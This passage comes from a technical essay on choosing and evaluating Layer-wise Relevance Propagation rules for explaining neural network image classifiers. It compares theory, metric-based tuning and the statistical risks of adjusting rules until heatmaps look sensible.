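A user who accepts the reference still has to decide how to measure the difference from it. Gibaru and Nyiri give an example in which one input contributes 1 to each of two hidden neurons, which contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. Comparing proportions at each neuron leads to the z-plus rule, which sends 4 units of relevance through the first hidden neuron. Their Sinkhorn rule compares the flow with the reference connection by connection and sends only 3.33, because this comparison also takes the lower layer into account. If the first hidden neuron's incoming weight is multiplied by nine and its outgoing weight divided by nine, the network computes the same function, but the Sinkhorn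 rule now sends 4.29 through that neuron, while the z-plus rule still sends 4.

The theory still has some practical value, since its conservation condition leads directly to the fallback for alpha2-beta1. It also allows α and β to differ between neurons, but it doesn't determine their values.

### What Shapley values settle

Shapley values are a useful comparison because a uniqueness theorem does apply to them. They are the only attribution that meets four conditions:

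- The relevances add up to the difference between the output and the output at a baseline.
- A feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- Two features with the same effect get the same relevance.
- If a function is the sum of two others, its relevances are the sums of theirs.

Sixt and Landgraf point out that deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable set of conditions that only one solution satisfies.

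The user must still choose a baseline. With a baseline of (0, 0), the example neuron outputs 2 if only the first input changes to its actual value, 0 if only the second does and 1 if both do. The first input adds 2 if it changes first and 1 if it changes second, an average of 1.5. The second input adds 0 if it changes first and −1 if it changes second, an average of −0.5. None of the three rules gives these Shapley values, (1.5, −0.5).

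The Shapley values are (1, 0) with the z-plus root (0.5, 1) as the baseline and (0.8, 0.2) with the w-squared root. They equal the relevances from the corresponding rule because the neuron never switches off on the way from the baseline to the actual inputs. With the origin as the baseline, the neuron stays off if the second input changes first, so the Shapley values differ from the LRP-0 relevances.

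At a single neuron, choosing a baseline and choosing a root point are much the same problem, and neither theory settles it. For a whole network, Shapley values need only one baseline image, while deep Taylor decomposition needs a root point for each neuron that has relevance to pass down. A reader can look at a baseline image and judge whether it makes sense as a comparison, but can't do this for the millions of root points in a network like VGG-16.

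Shapley values are not an easy replacement for LRP, though. Computing them exactly requires the network's output for every subset of features, and even 30 features have over a billion subsets. People therefore use approximations, and Sixt and Landgraf note that these often assume the features are independent. Neighboring pixels in a photograph are correlated, so they violate this assumption.

### A rule without parameters

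A rule with nothing to tune might seem to avoid the problem. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, propose one that removes the division by a neuron's total input, which causes LRP-0's extreme values. In a fully connected layer, their rule is

$$R_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_k z_{jk} R_k ,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs of each neuron. At the earlier neuron with contributions of 4, 1 and −4.9, it replaces LRP-0's relevances of 160, 40 and −196 with 5.3, 1.3 and −6.5. The proportions are the same, but the neuron no longer dominates the layer below.

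In return, the rule no longer conserves relevance in any useful sense. Nyiri and Gibaru say that the relevances add up to the output "up to a factor", which is true of any nonzero total. The factor also varies between images, because the rule multiplies each neuron's relevance by its total input, so strongly active neurons gain influence at each layer. Suppose two hidden neurons without biases have activations that add up to the output. If the activations are 1 and 3 for one image and 2 and 2 for another, the output is 4 both times, but the total relevance is 25% higher for the first image. Gibaru and Nyiri's later entropy theory requires exact conservation, so it doesn't cover this rule.

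Relative LRP also depends on the scale of the hidden neurons. Suppose two inputs, both equal to 1, feed separate hidden neurons, and each neuron adds 1 to the output. The inputs get equal relevance. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the output doesn't change for any input values, but the first input gets 91% of the relevance.

In networks with skip connections, Nyiri and Gibaru found visible artifacts unless they rescaled the relevances from the block and the skip connection before adding them. They acknowledge that this rescaling can again involve dividing by small values.

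They tested the rule on a small classifier of handwritten digits by keeping the most relevant pixels and making the rest black. With only the 5% of pixels with the largest absolute relevance kept, accuracy was above 98% for every digit. But the other rules also quickly reached more than 95% as the share of pixels grew, so the test hardly distinguished between the rules.

LRP-0, z-plus and the flat rule have no parameters, yet they produce different heatmaps. Without parameters, users can't tune a rule to get the heatmap they want, but that doesn't make the rule correct.

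### Which rules survive which requirements

Theory can still exclude rules if users say what they require. The table shows which rules for hidden layers meet four such requirements, leaving aside relevance that goes to biases.

| Rule | Conserves relevance | Unaffected by rescaling a hidden neuron | Gives zero to an input that contributes zero | Can show counterevidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
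| LRP-gamma | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| alpha2-beta1 with fallback | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| z-plus | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Flat | yes | yes | no | no |
| w-squared | yes | no | no | no |
| Sinkhorn rule | yes | no | yes | no |
| LRP-epsilon | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative LRP | no | no | yes | yes |

LRP-0, LRP-gamma with any finite γ, and LRP-alpha-beta with any positive β all meet the four requirements. The requirements also give no reason to prefer a γ of 0.25 over 0.5, and they don't determine the layer at which a composite should switch rules. A user may even have good reasons to drop a requirement. LRP-epsilon fails two of them because it absorbs relevance, which is also how it reduces noise.

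For ReLU networks, the further requirement of implementation invariance would single out LRP-0 among these rules. It requires that networks that compute the same function always get the same heatmap, and only LRP-0 meets it, provided that biases count as inputs. Choosing another rule to avoid LRP-0's noise means accepting that the heatmap depends partly on how the network arranges its calculation.

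## Can rules be chosen by measurement instead of by eye?

When theory allows several rules, users can compute heatmaps with each one, score them and keep the rule that scores best. This makes the choice repeatable, because it no longer depends on which heatmap looks right. But a rule that scores well on one measure can score badly on another.

### What each measure rewards

Pahde and colleagues sort the measures into five groups: faithfulness, localization, complexity, robustness and randomization.

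The oldest faithfulness test is pixel flipping. It replaces pixels with a fixed value, such as black or the average color, starting with the most relevant, and records how the output falls. Region perturbation does the same with patches. If $f(x^{(k)})$ is the output after $k$ of $L$ steps, the score is the average drop:

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right).$$

If the output starts at 10 and falls to 4, 2 and 1, the score is (0 + 6 + 8 + 9)/4 = 5.75. If another heatmap ranks the same patches so that the output falls to 9, 5 and 1, the score is 3.75. The score depends only on the order of the patches, so relevances of 100, 2 and 1 score the same as 3, 2 and 1. A high score therefore can't support a claim that one region mattered fifty times as much as another.

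Faithfulness correlation takes the sizes of the relevance scores into account. It replaces random sets of pixels and correlates the total relevance of each set with the resulting change in the model's output.

Two common measures of localization are mass accuracy and rank accuracy. Mass accuracy is the share of relevance that falls on the object. If the object covers K pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the K most relevant pixels that lie on it. In a four-pixel image with relevances of 90 and 1 on the object and 5 and 4 elsewhere, mass accuracy is 0.91. Rank accuracy is 0.5, because only one of the two most relevant pixels, those with 90 and 5, is on the object.

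To measure a heatmap's complexity, researchers usually calculate its sparseness with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The index is 0 if all pixels have the same absolute relevance and close to 1 if a single pixel has all the relevance. It is calculated from the heatmap alone, without reference to the network, so a heatmap with one bright pixel in a random place gets a nearly perfect score.

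Robustness tests add slight noise to the image and measure how much the heatmap changes, so a heatmap that never changed would score best. The randomization test compares the heatmaps for two classes and counts low similarity as good, even if the difference is only noise.

Pahde and colleagues' results for VGG-16 show how these measures disagree. The table gives the scores after merging batch normalization. Higher is better in the first four columns and lower is better in the last two.

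| Setting | Sparseness | Faithfulness | Rank accuracy | Mass accuracy | Change under noise | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-plus everywhere | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Composite, z-plus | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Composite, alpha2-beta1 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The alpha2-beta1 composite has the highest mass accuracy but the lowest rank accuracy, even though both measure localization. Someone who tuned for robustness alone would use z-plus everywhere, because it gives the most stable heatmaps. It also ties for the best rank accuracy, but it ignores the class, producing the same heatmap for a random class as for the correct one.

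Some of this conflict is hard to avoid. Pahde and colleagues found that merging batch normalization often made heatmaps for different classes more alike, which they attribute to better localization. If a photograph contains one object and the heatmaps for two classes both concentrate on it, the heatmaps tend to look similar.

### A grid search over gamma

Pahde and colleagues also searched for good values of γ on VGG-13, a smaller relative of VGG-16 with ten convolutional layers. They divided the layers into four groups: convolutions 1 to 3, convolutions 4 to 7, convolutions 8 to 10, and the fully connected layers of the classifier. Each group could have a γ of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10, ranging from LRP-0 to nearly z-plus. That makes 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, or 2,592 when each is counted both with and without merging batch normalization.

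Different layers mattered for different measures. Robustness depended on γ in the lowest convolutions, and γ in the other layer groups had no effect on it. How much the heatmap changed with the class depended mostly on γ in the classifier, which agrees with Sixt and colleagues' explanation of convergence.

For each value of γ in one group, Pahde and colleagues averaged the score over all 216 combinations of values in the other three groups. Averaging shows which layers matter most, but it can hide interactions. If a high γ in the upper convolutions did harm only when the classifier also had a high γ, the average would make it look slightly harmful whatever the classifier's γ.

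High values of γ in the lowest layers improved faithfulness, localization and sparseness, probably because they remove noise. These measurements give some support to the usual recipe of favoring positive contributions in the lower layers. Otherwise, the best combination of values was different for each measure, and these combinations produced visibly different heatmaps of the same photographs.

A user who reports that a search found the best γ has to say what it was best for. Pahde and colleagues ran the search to show that the parameters matter, and they don't recommend a single setting. They suggest that a search could also look for LRP settings that imitate a slower method such as SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. The search would then have a clear target, but the user would have to justify the choice of SHAP and its baseline.

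### An evolutionary search

A grid with six values and four groups is coarse. *EVO-LRP* instead gives each of VGG-16's 16 trainable layers its own parameter and searches with an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. The algorithm draws a set of candidate settings at random, scores them, shifts the distribution it draws from toward the best ones, and repeats. It needs no derivatives, which is useful because the measures have none with respect to the rule parameters.

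Each search used one rule for the whole network, either LRP-epsilon with ε between 0 and 1 or LRP-alpha-beta with α of at least 1. A search could try up to 30,000 settings, with 100 candidates per round for up to 300 rounds, and scored them on a random batch of 64 ImageNet photographs. The table compares the results with untuned LRP-0 and three non-LRP methods. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients averages gradients on a path from a baseline image, and LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the image.

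| Method | "Faithfulness correlation" | Sparseness | Change under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-alpha-beta, tuned | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| LRP-epsilon, tuned | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| LRP-0 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 1.16 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.48 | 0.62 |

The paper concludes that tuned LRP-alpha-beta gives faithful, sparse and stable explanations, but the faithfulness claim has a serious problem. The paper defines its faithfulness score as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't be greater than 1, but it reports 1.46 for its own method and 2.24 for LIME, so the scores must measure something else. Pahde and colleagues measured faithfulness correlation on VGG-16 with a different set of photographs and got values between 0.03 and 0.05.

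Even a correctly computed score of this type would stay the same if the sign of every relevance were reversed, because it uses the absolute value. A search could therefore select heatmaps that show evidence for the class as evidence against it.

The printed formula for sparseness doesn't match the results either. It divides the sum of the absolute relevances by the square root of the sum of their squares. Four pixels with a relevance of 1 each give 4/2 = 2, while a single pixel with all the relevance gives 1. The formula therefore gives diffuse heatmaps higher values, and it can't go below 1, but all the reported values are below 1. The paper cites earlier work that used the Gini index, so the software may have computed that instead. If so, the sparseness results could be sound, but a reader can't tell from the paper which measure the search maximized.

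Tuned LRP-epsilon scored lower on faithfulness than LRP-0. This is odd because the search could have chosen tiny values of ε, which would have made LRP-epsilon almost identical to LRP-0. Perhaps the search missed them, or the setting that scored best on the 64 photographs did worse on others. Another possible reason is that the LRP-0 results came from Captum, which may handle some layers differently.

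The comparison with other methods also gives LRP an advantage, because *EVO-LRP* describes a parameter search only for LRP. Tuning can greatly improve other methods too. In Arras and colleagues' experiments, changing the baseline for integrated gradients from black to the average color raised its mass accuracy from 0.27 to 0.71.

*EVO-LRP* also let the search choose a different rule for each layer, but this did not consistently beat a single rule with tuned parameters. This is only weak evidence against composites, because a search that can use any rule in any layer can also use the same rule everywhere, so its best setting should be at least as good on the tuning images. The paper attributes the result to the large number of combinations and the computation needed to search them.

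The heatmaps depended on the measure that guided the search. Tuning for sparseness produced outlines of objects, and tuning for faithfulness or robustness produced broad regions. The network was the same in every search, and an outline is sparser than a filled shape. The outlines are therefore poor evidence about what the network learned, although the paper suggests they may show that it recognizes objects by their contours.

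Tuning LRP-alpha-beta for two measures at once produced a setting that scored 1.44 on faithfulness and 0.67 on sparseness, about the same as the best score for each measure separately. Doing well on one measure therefore doesn't always mean doing worse on another, at least within one family of rules.

None of the three measures tests whether the heatmap changes with the class being explained, even though LRP-alpha-beta heatmaps tend not to. *EVO-LRP* shows heatmaps that separate a loaf of bread from a wine bottle, but only after subtracting the average heatmap over all classes. This subtraction has the same drawback as Gu and colleagues' remedy.

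### Patch size, fill value and order

A faithfulness test also requires the user to choose the size of the patches, what to replace them with, and whether to start with the most or least relevant. *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bermúdez Schettino, 2022), a master's thesis at TU Berlin, shows how these choices affect a search for propagation rules.

In the thesis, Bermúdez Schettino tuned two composites for VGG-16 on 50 photographs of axolotls. Both composites use z-B in the first layer. The mixed composite then uses LRP-gamma, LRP-epsilon and LRP-0 from the lower to the upper layers. The other uses LRP-gamma in all the remaining layers, with γ decreasing toward the output. For each composite, Bermúdez Schettino tried 16 values between 0 and 1 for each of two parameters, which gave 256 combinations.

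The test divided each photograph into 784 patches of 8 by 8 pixels and replaced them in order of relevance, using inpainting to fill each patch to match its surroundings. The score was the area under the curve of the network's output as patches were replaced. A small area is better when the most relevant patches are replaced first, and a large area is better when they are replaced last.

| Composite | Patches replaced first | Best setting | Area |
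|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Most relevant | γ = 0.27, ε = 1 | 243 |
| Mixed | Least relevant | γ = 0.14, ε = 1 | 629 |
| Decreasing γ | Most relevant | γ = 0.14, then 0.04 | 251 |
| Decreasing γ | Least relevant | γ = 0.07, then 0.07 | 605 |

Reversing the order halved the best γ for the mixed composite. The least relevant patches include those with negative relevance, and a higher γ suppresses negative relevance, so it makes sense that the best γ is lower in this version of the test. The best ε was 1 in both cases, the highest value tested. A higher value might have done better, although Bermúdez Schettino reports that scores leveled off above 1 in earlier trials.

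Bermúdez Schettino concludes that no setting is best overall, because the result depends so much on the evaluation measure. The same experiments suggest that the exact setting may not matter much. The two composites differed by only about 3% when the most relevant patches were removed first. The four winning heatmaps looked almost the same and resembled the one from the mixed composite's standard setting. But the experiments used only 50 photographs of one kind of animal, so it is hard to know whether this holds more generally.

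The fill value can matter more than the order in which patches are replaced. In the thesis, when patches were filled with random colors instead of inpainting, the output curves for a test photograph no longer behaved as expected for any of the orders. Replacing patches can produce images unlike any in the training data, so the output may fall because the image has become strange. Arras and colleagues make the same objection to perturbation tests in general.

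The fill value can even determine which rule scores better. The earlier neuron has one white pixel of value 1, one black pixel of value 0, and weights of 1 and −1, so its output is 1. LRP-0 assigns a relevance of 1 to the white pixel and 0 to the black one, while z-B assigns 0.5 to each.

| Fill value | Output after replacing the white pixel | Output after replacing the black pixel |
|---|---|---|
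| Black, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gray, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Filling with black suggests that only the white pixel matters, which agrees with LRP-0. Filling with gray makes the two pixels equally important, which agrees with z-B. Filling with white suggests that only the black pixel matters, which agrees with neither rule. The fill value has the same role as a baseline for Shapley values or a root point in deep Taylor decomposition, so a user who picks a rule with this test is indirectly picking it through the fill color.

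Patch size limits how much detail the test can check. In a four-pixel patch, relevances of 8, 0, 0 and 0 have the same sum as 2, 2, 2 and 2, so both heatmaps rank the patch the same. A test that replaces whole patches therefore can't support a claim that the network relied on a thin line within them. Smaller patches show more detail but take longer to test and leave more of the object visible in the surrounding pixels.

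### Ranking rules against known objects

CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, leaves the images unchanged, so it needs no fill values. It uses the question-answering task with cubes, spheres and cylinders. Because the software that draws the images also records which pixels belong to each object, the researchers can measure how much relevance falls on the object the question is about. The background is plain gray, so the network is less likely to rely on it than on the background of a photograph.

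Arras and colleagues compared several LRP settings on 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, counting only those the network answered correctly. The best setting used z-B in the first layer and z-plus in all the others, and reached a mass accuracy of 0.85 and a rank accuracy of 0.72. Using z-plus in the first layer as well gave 0.80 and 0.69. Replacing z-plus with LRP-epsilon in the last three layers of the best setting made the results slightly worse or left them the same. Extending LRP-epsilon to all fully connected layers gave consistently worse results, and using it in every layer gave very poor ones.

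The same LRP setting scored best on both accuracy measures. Arras and colleagues tested their assumption about where the relevance should lie by repeating the tuning with questions about color, which the network can answer only from the object itself. For questions about shape, the network could also use the object's shadow, which the benchmark counts as background. On the color questions, the best setting scored 0.87, but the composite with LRP-epsilon in the last three layers now did equally well.

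The scores also depend on how the relevances of each pixel's three color channels are combined into one number. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways and kept the best for each explanation method and measure. For mass accuracy, the best ways squared the relevances. If the object has a relevance of 3 and the background 1, the object's share is 75%, but squaring raises it to 9 out of 10, or 90%. The mass accuracy of 0.85 is therefore a share of squared relevance, and the object may have received less than 85% of the relevance before squaring.

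Arras and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned and scored each method on the same questions, without a separate test set. They then applied the chosen settings to 100,000 questions that were more complex. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.82 under the strictest definition of the relevant objects, so the setting also works for new questions. But both sets of questions use the same 10,000 pictures, so this result doesn't show how well the setting works on new pictures.

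More seriously, the benchmark doesn't test whether the heatmap changes with the answer. Sixt and Landgraf found that z-plus heatmaps on this task hardly change. For the top-ranked combination, z-B with z-plus, Pahde and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.98 to 1.00 between heatmaps for different answers.

Arras and colleagues' ranking also conflicts with the results of tests that randomize a network's weights. In their evaluation, guided backpropagation put 58% of its relevance on the right object, compared with only 9% for Grad-CAM, but of the two, only Grad-CAM passes the randomization tests. The two kinds of test measure different things, since a method can find the right object without being sensitive to the class.

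### Tuning for a practical task

Another approach is to judge rules by how useful their relevances are for another task. *Pruning by Explaining* (2019) uses LRP to decide which weights or filters to remove from a convolutional network. If the network stays accurate after losing the parts with the lowest relevance, then LRP correctly identified parts it could do without. The paper reports good results on several datasets, especially when the network was not retrained afterward and little data was available. According to Arras and colleagues, using z-plus in every layer works very well for pruning.

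Researchers have since applied the idea to newer networks. *C-SWAP* (2025), another paper on pruning, cites a 2024 work whose title describes optimizing attribution methods to prune both convolutional networks and transformers. *EVO-LRP* reports that AttnLRP's parameters for explaining transformers were also chosen by grid search.

Pruning has a clear measure of success, the accuracy of the smaller network, and requires no object outlines or fill value. But it tests the relevance of parts of the network over many images, and the best rule for pruning may not give the best heatmap of a single photograph. Two neurons may also be redundant, so that removing either one doesn't reduce accuracy. A rule that gives one of them no relevance would then do better in a pruning test, even if both contributed to the output.

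### Lucky settings and flawed measures

A search can overfit by finding a setting that does well only on the images used for tuning. If 256 settings were equally good, but chance independently shifted each average score by about 0.01, the best-scoring setting would appear almost 0.03 better than it is. This is about the difference in faithfulness between z-plus everywhere and the composites on VGG-16. The effect would usually be smaller because similar settings tend to have similar errors on the same images, but it grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of images.

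Testing the best-scoring setting on new images solves this problem because a setting that won by luck loses its advantage there. This doesn't help if the measure is flawed. If a rule's heatmaps highlight the object whichever class is being explained, they will do so on new images too, and the rule's localization score will stay high.

In ImageNet photographs, the object is also usually near the center. Arras and colleagues note that a method that always points to the center does well on some localization tests, although it uses neither the image nor the network. Pahde and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments on Pascal VOC, where the objects are less central and are marked with exact outlines instead of boxes. The mass accuracy of the alpha2-beta1 composite on VGG-16 fell from 0.77 to 0.44. Part of the drop comes from the tighter outlines, but it still shows how much a good score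 can depend on the choice of images.

Region perturbation can also reward a heatmap just for covering the object. Blurring most of a dog will usually lower the score for "dog", even if the heatmap is wrong about which parts of the dog mattered.

Combining the measures into one score doesn't remove these problems, because the user has to decide how much each measure counts. With the VGG-16 scores above, more weight on sparseness favors the alpha2-beta1 composite, and more weight on class differences favors the z-plus composite. Someone who sets the weights after seeing the heatmaps can therefore make either composite score higher.

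### Why a fixed criterion is still better than taste

Despite these problems, measurement still has advantages over judging heatmaps by eye. A person's idea of a good heatmap can change from one photograph to the next, and nobody else can repeat the judgment exactly. A heatmap that looks good can also score badly, as DenseNet's concise heatmaps did on the faithfulness test before merging.

Measurement seems better at excluding bad settings than at finding a single best one. LRP-epsilon in every layer did very poorly on CLEVR-XAI, and a low γ in the lowest layers of VGG-13 did worse on faithfulness, localization and sparseness. Users can drop such settings with some confidence. The remaining settings often differ so little that their ranking depends on the measure or the images.

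The measure should match the claim the heatmap is meant to support. Region perturbation suits a claim about which areas the output depends on. For a claim about why a network preferred "cat" to "dog", it would make more sense to measure how much replacing the patches reduces the difference between the two logits. Localization can't support a claim that the network relies on the object, because it assumes that the network does.

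Before looking at any heatmaps, the user can write down the measure, the patch size, the fill value and the list of candidate settings. After tuning on one set of images, the user tests the best setting on another and reports its score next to that of the standard setting. It also helps to check the chosen setting with a measure not used in tuning. For example, if the setting was chosen by localization, the user can check how similar its heatmaps are for different classes.

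Choosing rules by measurement takes longer than making heatmaps. In Bermúdez Schettino's experiments, computing the explanations took about 4 seconds and the perturbation test about 5 minutes. The extra time is easier to justify if one search serves a whole study. Searching for a new setting for every photograph would also leave no new images on which to check the choice.

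## Does tuning rules until heatmaps look sensible weaken them as evidence?

Many users tune rules without a formal search, changing a rule if the heatmap seems odd and stopping when it seems right. Suppose someone does this with a photograph of a dog on a lawn, then publishes the resulting heatmap, which highlights the dog, as evidence that the network used the dog.

The heatmap supports the claim that the network used the dog only to the extent that the heatmap would have looked different if the network had used something else, such as the lawn. If the user applies a composite once, the heatmap can differ in this way. But if the user would have replaced any heatmap that highlighted the lawn, the published one was likely to highlight the dog whatever the network used.

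### What each further attempt costs

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a heatmap counts as sensible if it centers on the object. Suppose a composite gives a sensible heatmap with probability 0.7 if the network uses the object and 0.2 if it doesn't. A sensible heatmap is then 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times as likely if the network uses the object. For someone who thought both possibilities equally likely, seeing a sensible heatmap raises the probability that the network uses the object from 50% to 78%.

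Now suppose the user tries up to $n$ composites and keeps the first sensible heatmap. If each composite independently has probability $p$ of producing one, the user finds a sensible heatmap with probability $1 - (1 - p)^n$.

| Composites the user is willing to try | Sensible heatmap if the network uses the object | Sensible heatmap if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of object use, starting from 50% |
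|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.50 | 78% |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 2.53 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.99 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.48 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 53% |

A user who tries ten composites will almost always find a sensible heatmap if the network uses the object, but will also find one 89% of the time if it doesn't. The heatmap is therefore almost no evidence that the network uses the object, even though it looks as good as before.

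Tuning weakens the evidence most when the composites succeed or fail independently. If all ten succeed or fail together, trying another never changes the result, so the ratio stays at 3.5. Real composites lie between these extremes. For example, if they all agree on half of the photographs and are independent on the rest, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.55, and the ratio is 1.56.

How much tuning weakens heatmaps as evidence therefore depends on what the user varies. Bermúdez Schettino's four winning settings gave almost the same heatmap, so trying all four would have weakened the evidence little. Switching between signed rules and rules that favor positive contributions weakens it more, because these often give different heatmaps.

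The ratios in the table are for a reader who sees only the final heatmap. A reader who knows about every attempt can judge the claim more accurately, because the discarded heatmaps are evidence too. If the first composite gave the sensible heatmap, the ratio is 3.5, even if the user would have gone on trying. If it took four attempts and the composites are independent, the probability of three odd heatmaps followed by a sensible one is 0.3³ × 0.7 = 0.019 if the network uses the object, and 0.8³ × 0.2 = 0.102 if it doesn't. The ratio is 0.18, so the full record is evidence against the claim that the network uses the object, by more than five to one.

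### How LRP users choose their rules

Nobody seems to have surveyed how often people tune rules this way, but several papers describe something like it. In 2015, Montavon and colleagues wrote that α and ε are typically chosen so that the heatmaps "have the desired quality", and they found that the best values differed in each setting. Nyiri and Gibaru think the main problem with the modified LRP rules is that users have to adjust parameters or mix rules depending on the dataset. They are promoting a rival rule, but their description agrees with Kohlbrenner and colleagues' remark that composites emerged from human observation.

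These statements don't show that users retune for every photograph. "Desired quality" could mean only low noise, and a preference for that would weaken heatmaps as evidence less than a preference for particular objects.

Choosing a rule because its heatmaps are easy to read is sometimes hard to separate from choosing it because of what the heatmaps show. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a study of programs that learn to play video games, uses LRP as its main method because it gives sharp heatmaps with a "strong focus on image objects". Sharpness makes a heatmap easier to read, but a focus on objects is partly a claim about what the network uses. The study mainly compares how relevance shifts between objects during training, using the same set of inputs throughout. If LRP exaggerated the relevance of a game's ball by the same factor at every stage,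 an increase over time would still be an increase. The preference for object-focused heatmaps matters more for a claim about how much of the relevance falls on the ball at one stage.

Other users copy their rules from earlier work. *Interpretable Deep Learning for the Remote Characterisation of Ambulation in Multiple Sclerosis* (2021), which applies LRP to smartphone recordings of people walking, follows earlier work in using LRP-alpha-beta in the convolutional layers and LRP-epsilon with ε = 0.01 in the fully connected ones. A user who copies a composite without trying others has not fitted it to the new data, so the heatmaps could still have failed to look sensible. But if the earlier researchers chose the composite because it favored what they expected to see, that bias carries over to the new study.

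### Flexible analysis in psychology

Psychologists have studied the same problem with statistical tests. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many choices that researchers make while collecting and analyzing data. These choices matter most when researchers can make them after seeing the results and still defend them.

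Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect, where a standard test should report an effect 5% of the time. They gave an imaginary researcher one or more of four freedoms and counted how often at least one analysis was significant.

| What the researcher may do | False positives |
|---|---|
| Choose between two outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Add ten observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
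| Control for gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Drop one of three experimental conditions, or not | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

They also used such freedoms in a real experiment with 20 students. Those who had listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were almost a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than those who had listened to an instrumental piece. The difference was statistically significant after adjusting for the age of the students' fathers.

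Users can tune rules this way without being dishonest. Simmons and colleagues attribute such choices in data analysis to ambiguity about the right method and the wish for a significant result. In about 30 articles, they found that researchers had used different cutoffs to exclude reaction times as "too fast", including 100, 150, 200 and 300 milliseconds. No cutoff was clearly wrong, so researchers could justify any of them. Many composites can be justified in the same way, and a user can try several in seconds.

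A researcher can have this problem after running only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four procedures, and each has a counterpart in LRP:

- The researcher has only one possible test. An LRP user might apply one rule to everything.
- The researcher picks a test from several before seeing the data. An LRP user might write down a composite in advance.
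- The researcher runs one test, but would have run another if the data had been different. An LRP user might publish the first heatmap because it shows the dog, but would have changed the rules if it had shown the lawn.
- The researcher runs many tests and reports the best. An LRP user might make ten heatmaps and publish the most convincing one.

Gelman and Loken think that many researchers follow the third procedure and sincerely deny following the fourth. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), the edited version of their paper in American Scientist, explains that a p-value counts as evidence only if the researcher would have done the same analysis on different data. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, describes the problem in terms of replications, in which a new sample could lead the researcher to choose a different analysis, and the alternative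 analyses count as additional tests.

This argument applies only partly to heatmaps. A p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with other data, but the likelihood ratio for a first attempt does not, if the reader knows it was the first. Readers of a paper that shows one heatmap seldom learn whether it was the first attempt.

The third procedure also covers flexible interpretation. Gelman and Loken discuss an experiment on extrasensory perception in which students seemed able to predict the position of erotic pictures but not of others. The researcher could have attributed better results in the second half of the experiment to learning, or better results in the first half to fatigue. In the same way, a heatmap of a dog may seem sensible if it highlights the head, the outline, the fur or even the leash. Suppose that accepting any of these raises the probabilities for a single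 composite from 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.6. The ratio then falls from 3.5 to 1.5, even though the user tried only one composite.

Statistical tests also have a known error rate, at least on paper, whereas LRP has no equivalent of the 5%. Its uncertainty comes from not knowing how often a composite would highlight the dog if the network used the lawn, rather than from random sampling, since the same network, photograph and composite always give the same heatmap. Readers therefore can't correct for ten attempts as they might correct a p-value for ten tests.

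### Preferring the object hides the background

Tuning toward sensible heatmaps affects some findings more than others. Suppose a network relies on the object in 80 of 100 photographs and on the background in the other 20. Suppose also that the invented probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 still apply, and that every heatmap that doesn't center on the object points to the background.

| Procedure | Heatmaps that point to the right part | Cases of background use that the heatmaps reveal |
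|---|---|---|
| One fixed composite | 72 of 100 | 16 of 20 |
| Up to ten independent composites, until a heatmap centers on the object | 82 of 100 | 2 of 20 |
| Coloring in the object by hand | 80 of 100 | 0 of 20 |

Tuning raises the heatmaps' overall accuracy from 72 to 82 because the network usually does rely on the object, so someone who checked a random selection would conclude that tuning had worked. But coloring in the object by hand, without looking at the network, would be almost as accurate. After tuning, the user can no longer find the exceptions, such as a classifier that recognizes horses by a copyright tag.

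Each decision to try another rule can still seem reasonable. Of the 40 heatmaps from the fixed composite that point to the background, 24 are wrong, so a user who blames the rule for an odd heatmap will be right more often than not. Tuning weakens the evidence because the user acts on this suspicion every time but never applies it to heatmaps that point to the object.

Sixt and Landgraf point out that because nobody fully understands the network, an odd heatmap can come from a failure of the method or from unexpected behavior of the network, and the heatmap alone doesn't show which. A user who always blames the method will never learn about the unexpected behavior.

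For the same reason, trying many composites weakens only the evidence for the conclusion the user wanted. Suppose the user tries ten composites hoping to see the dog, and all ten highlight the lawn. If the composites always agree, this result favors background use by 0.8/0.3, or 2.7 to 1, the same as a single heatmap that highlights the lawn. If they are partly independent, the result is stronger evidence than a single heatmap.

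### When someone has an interest in the explanation

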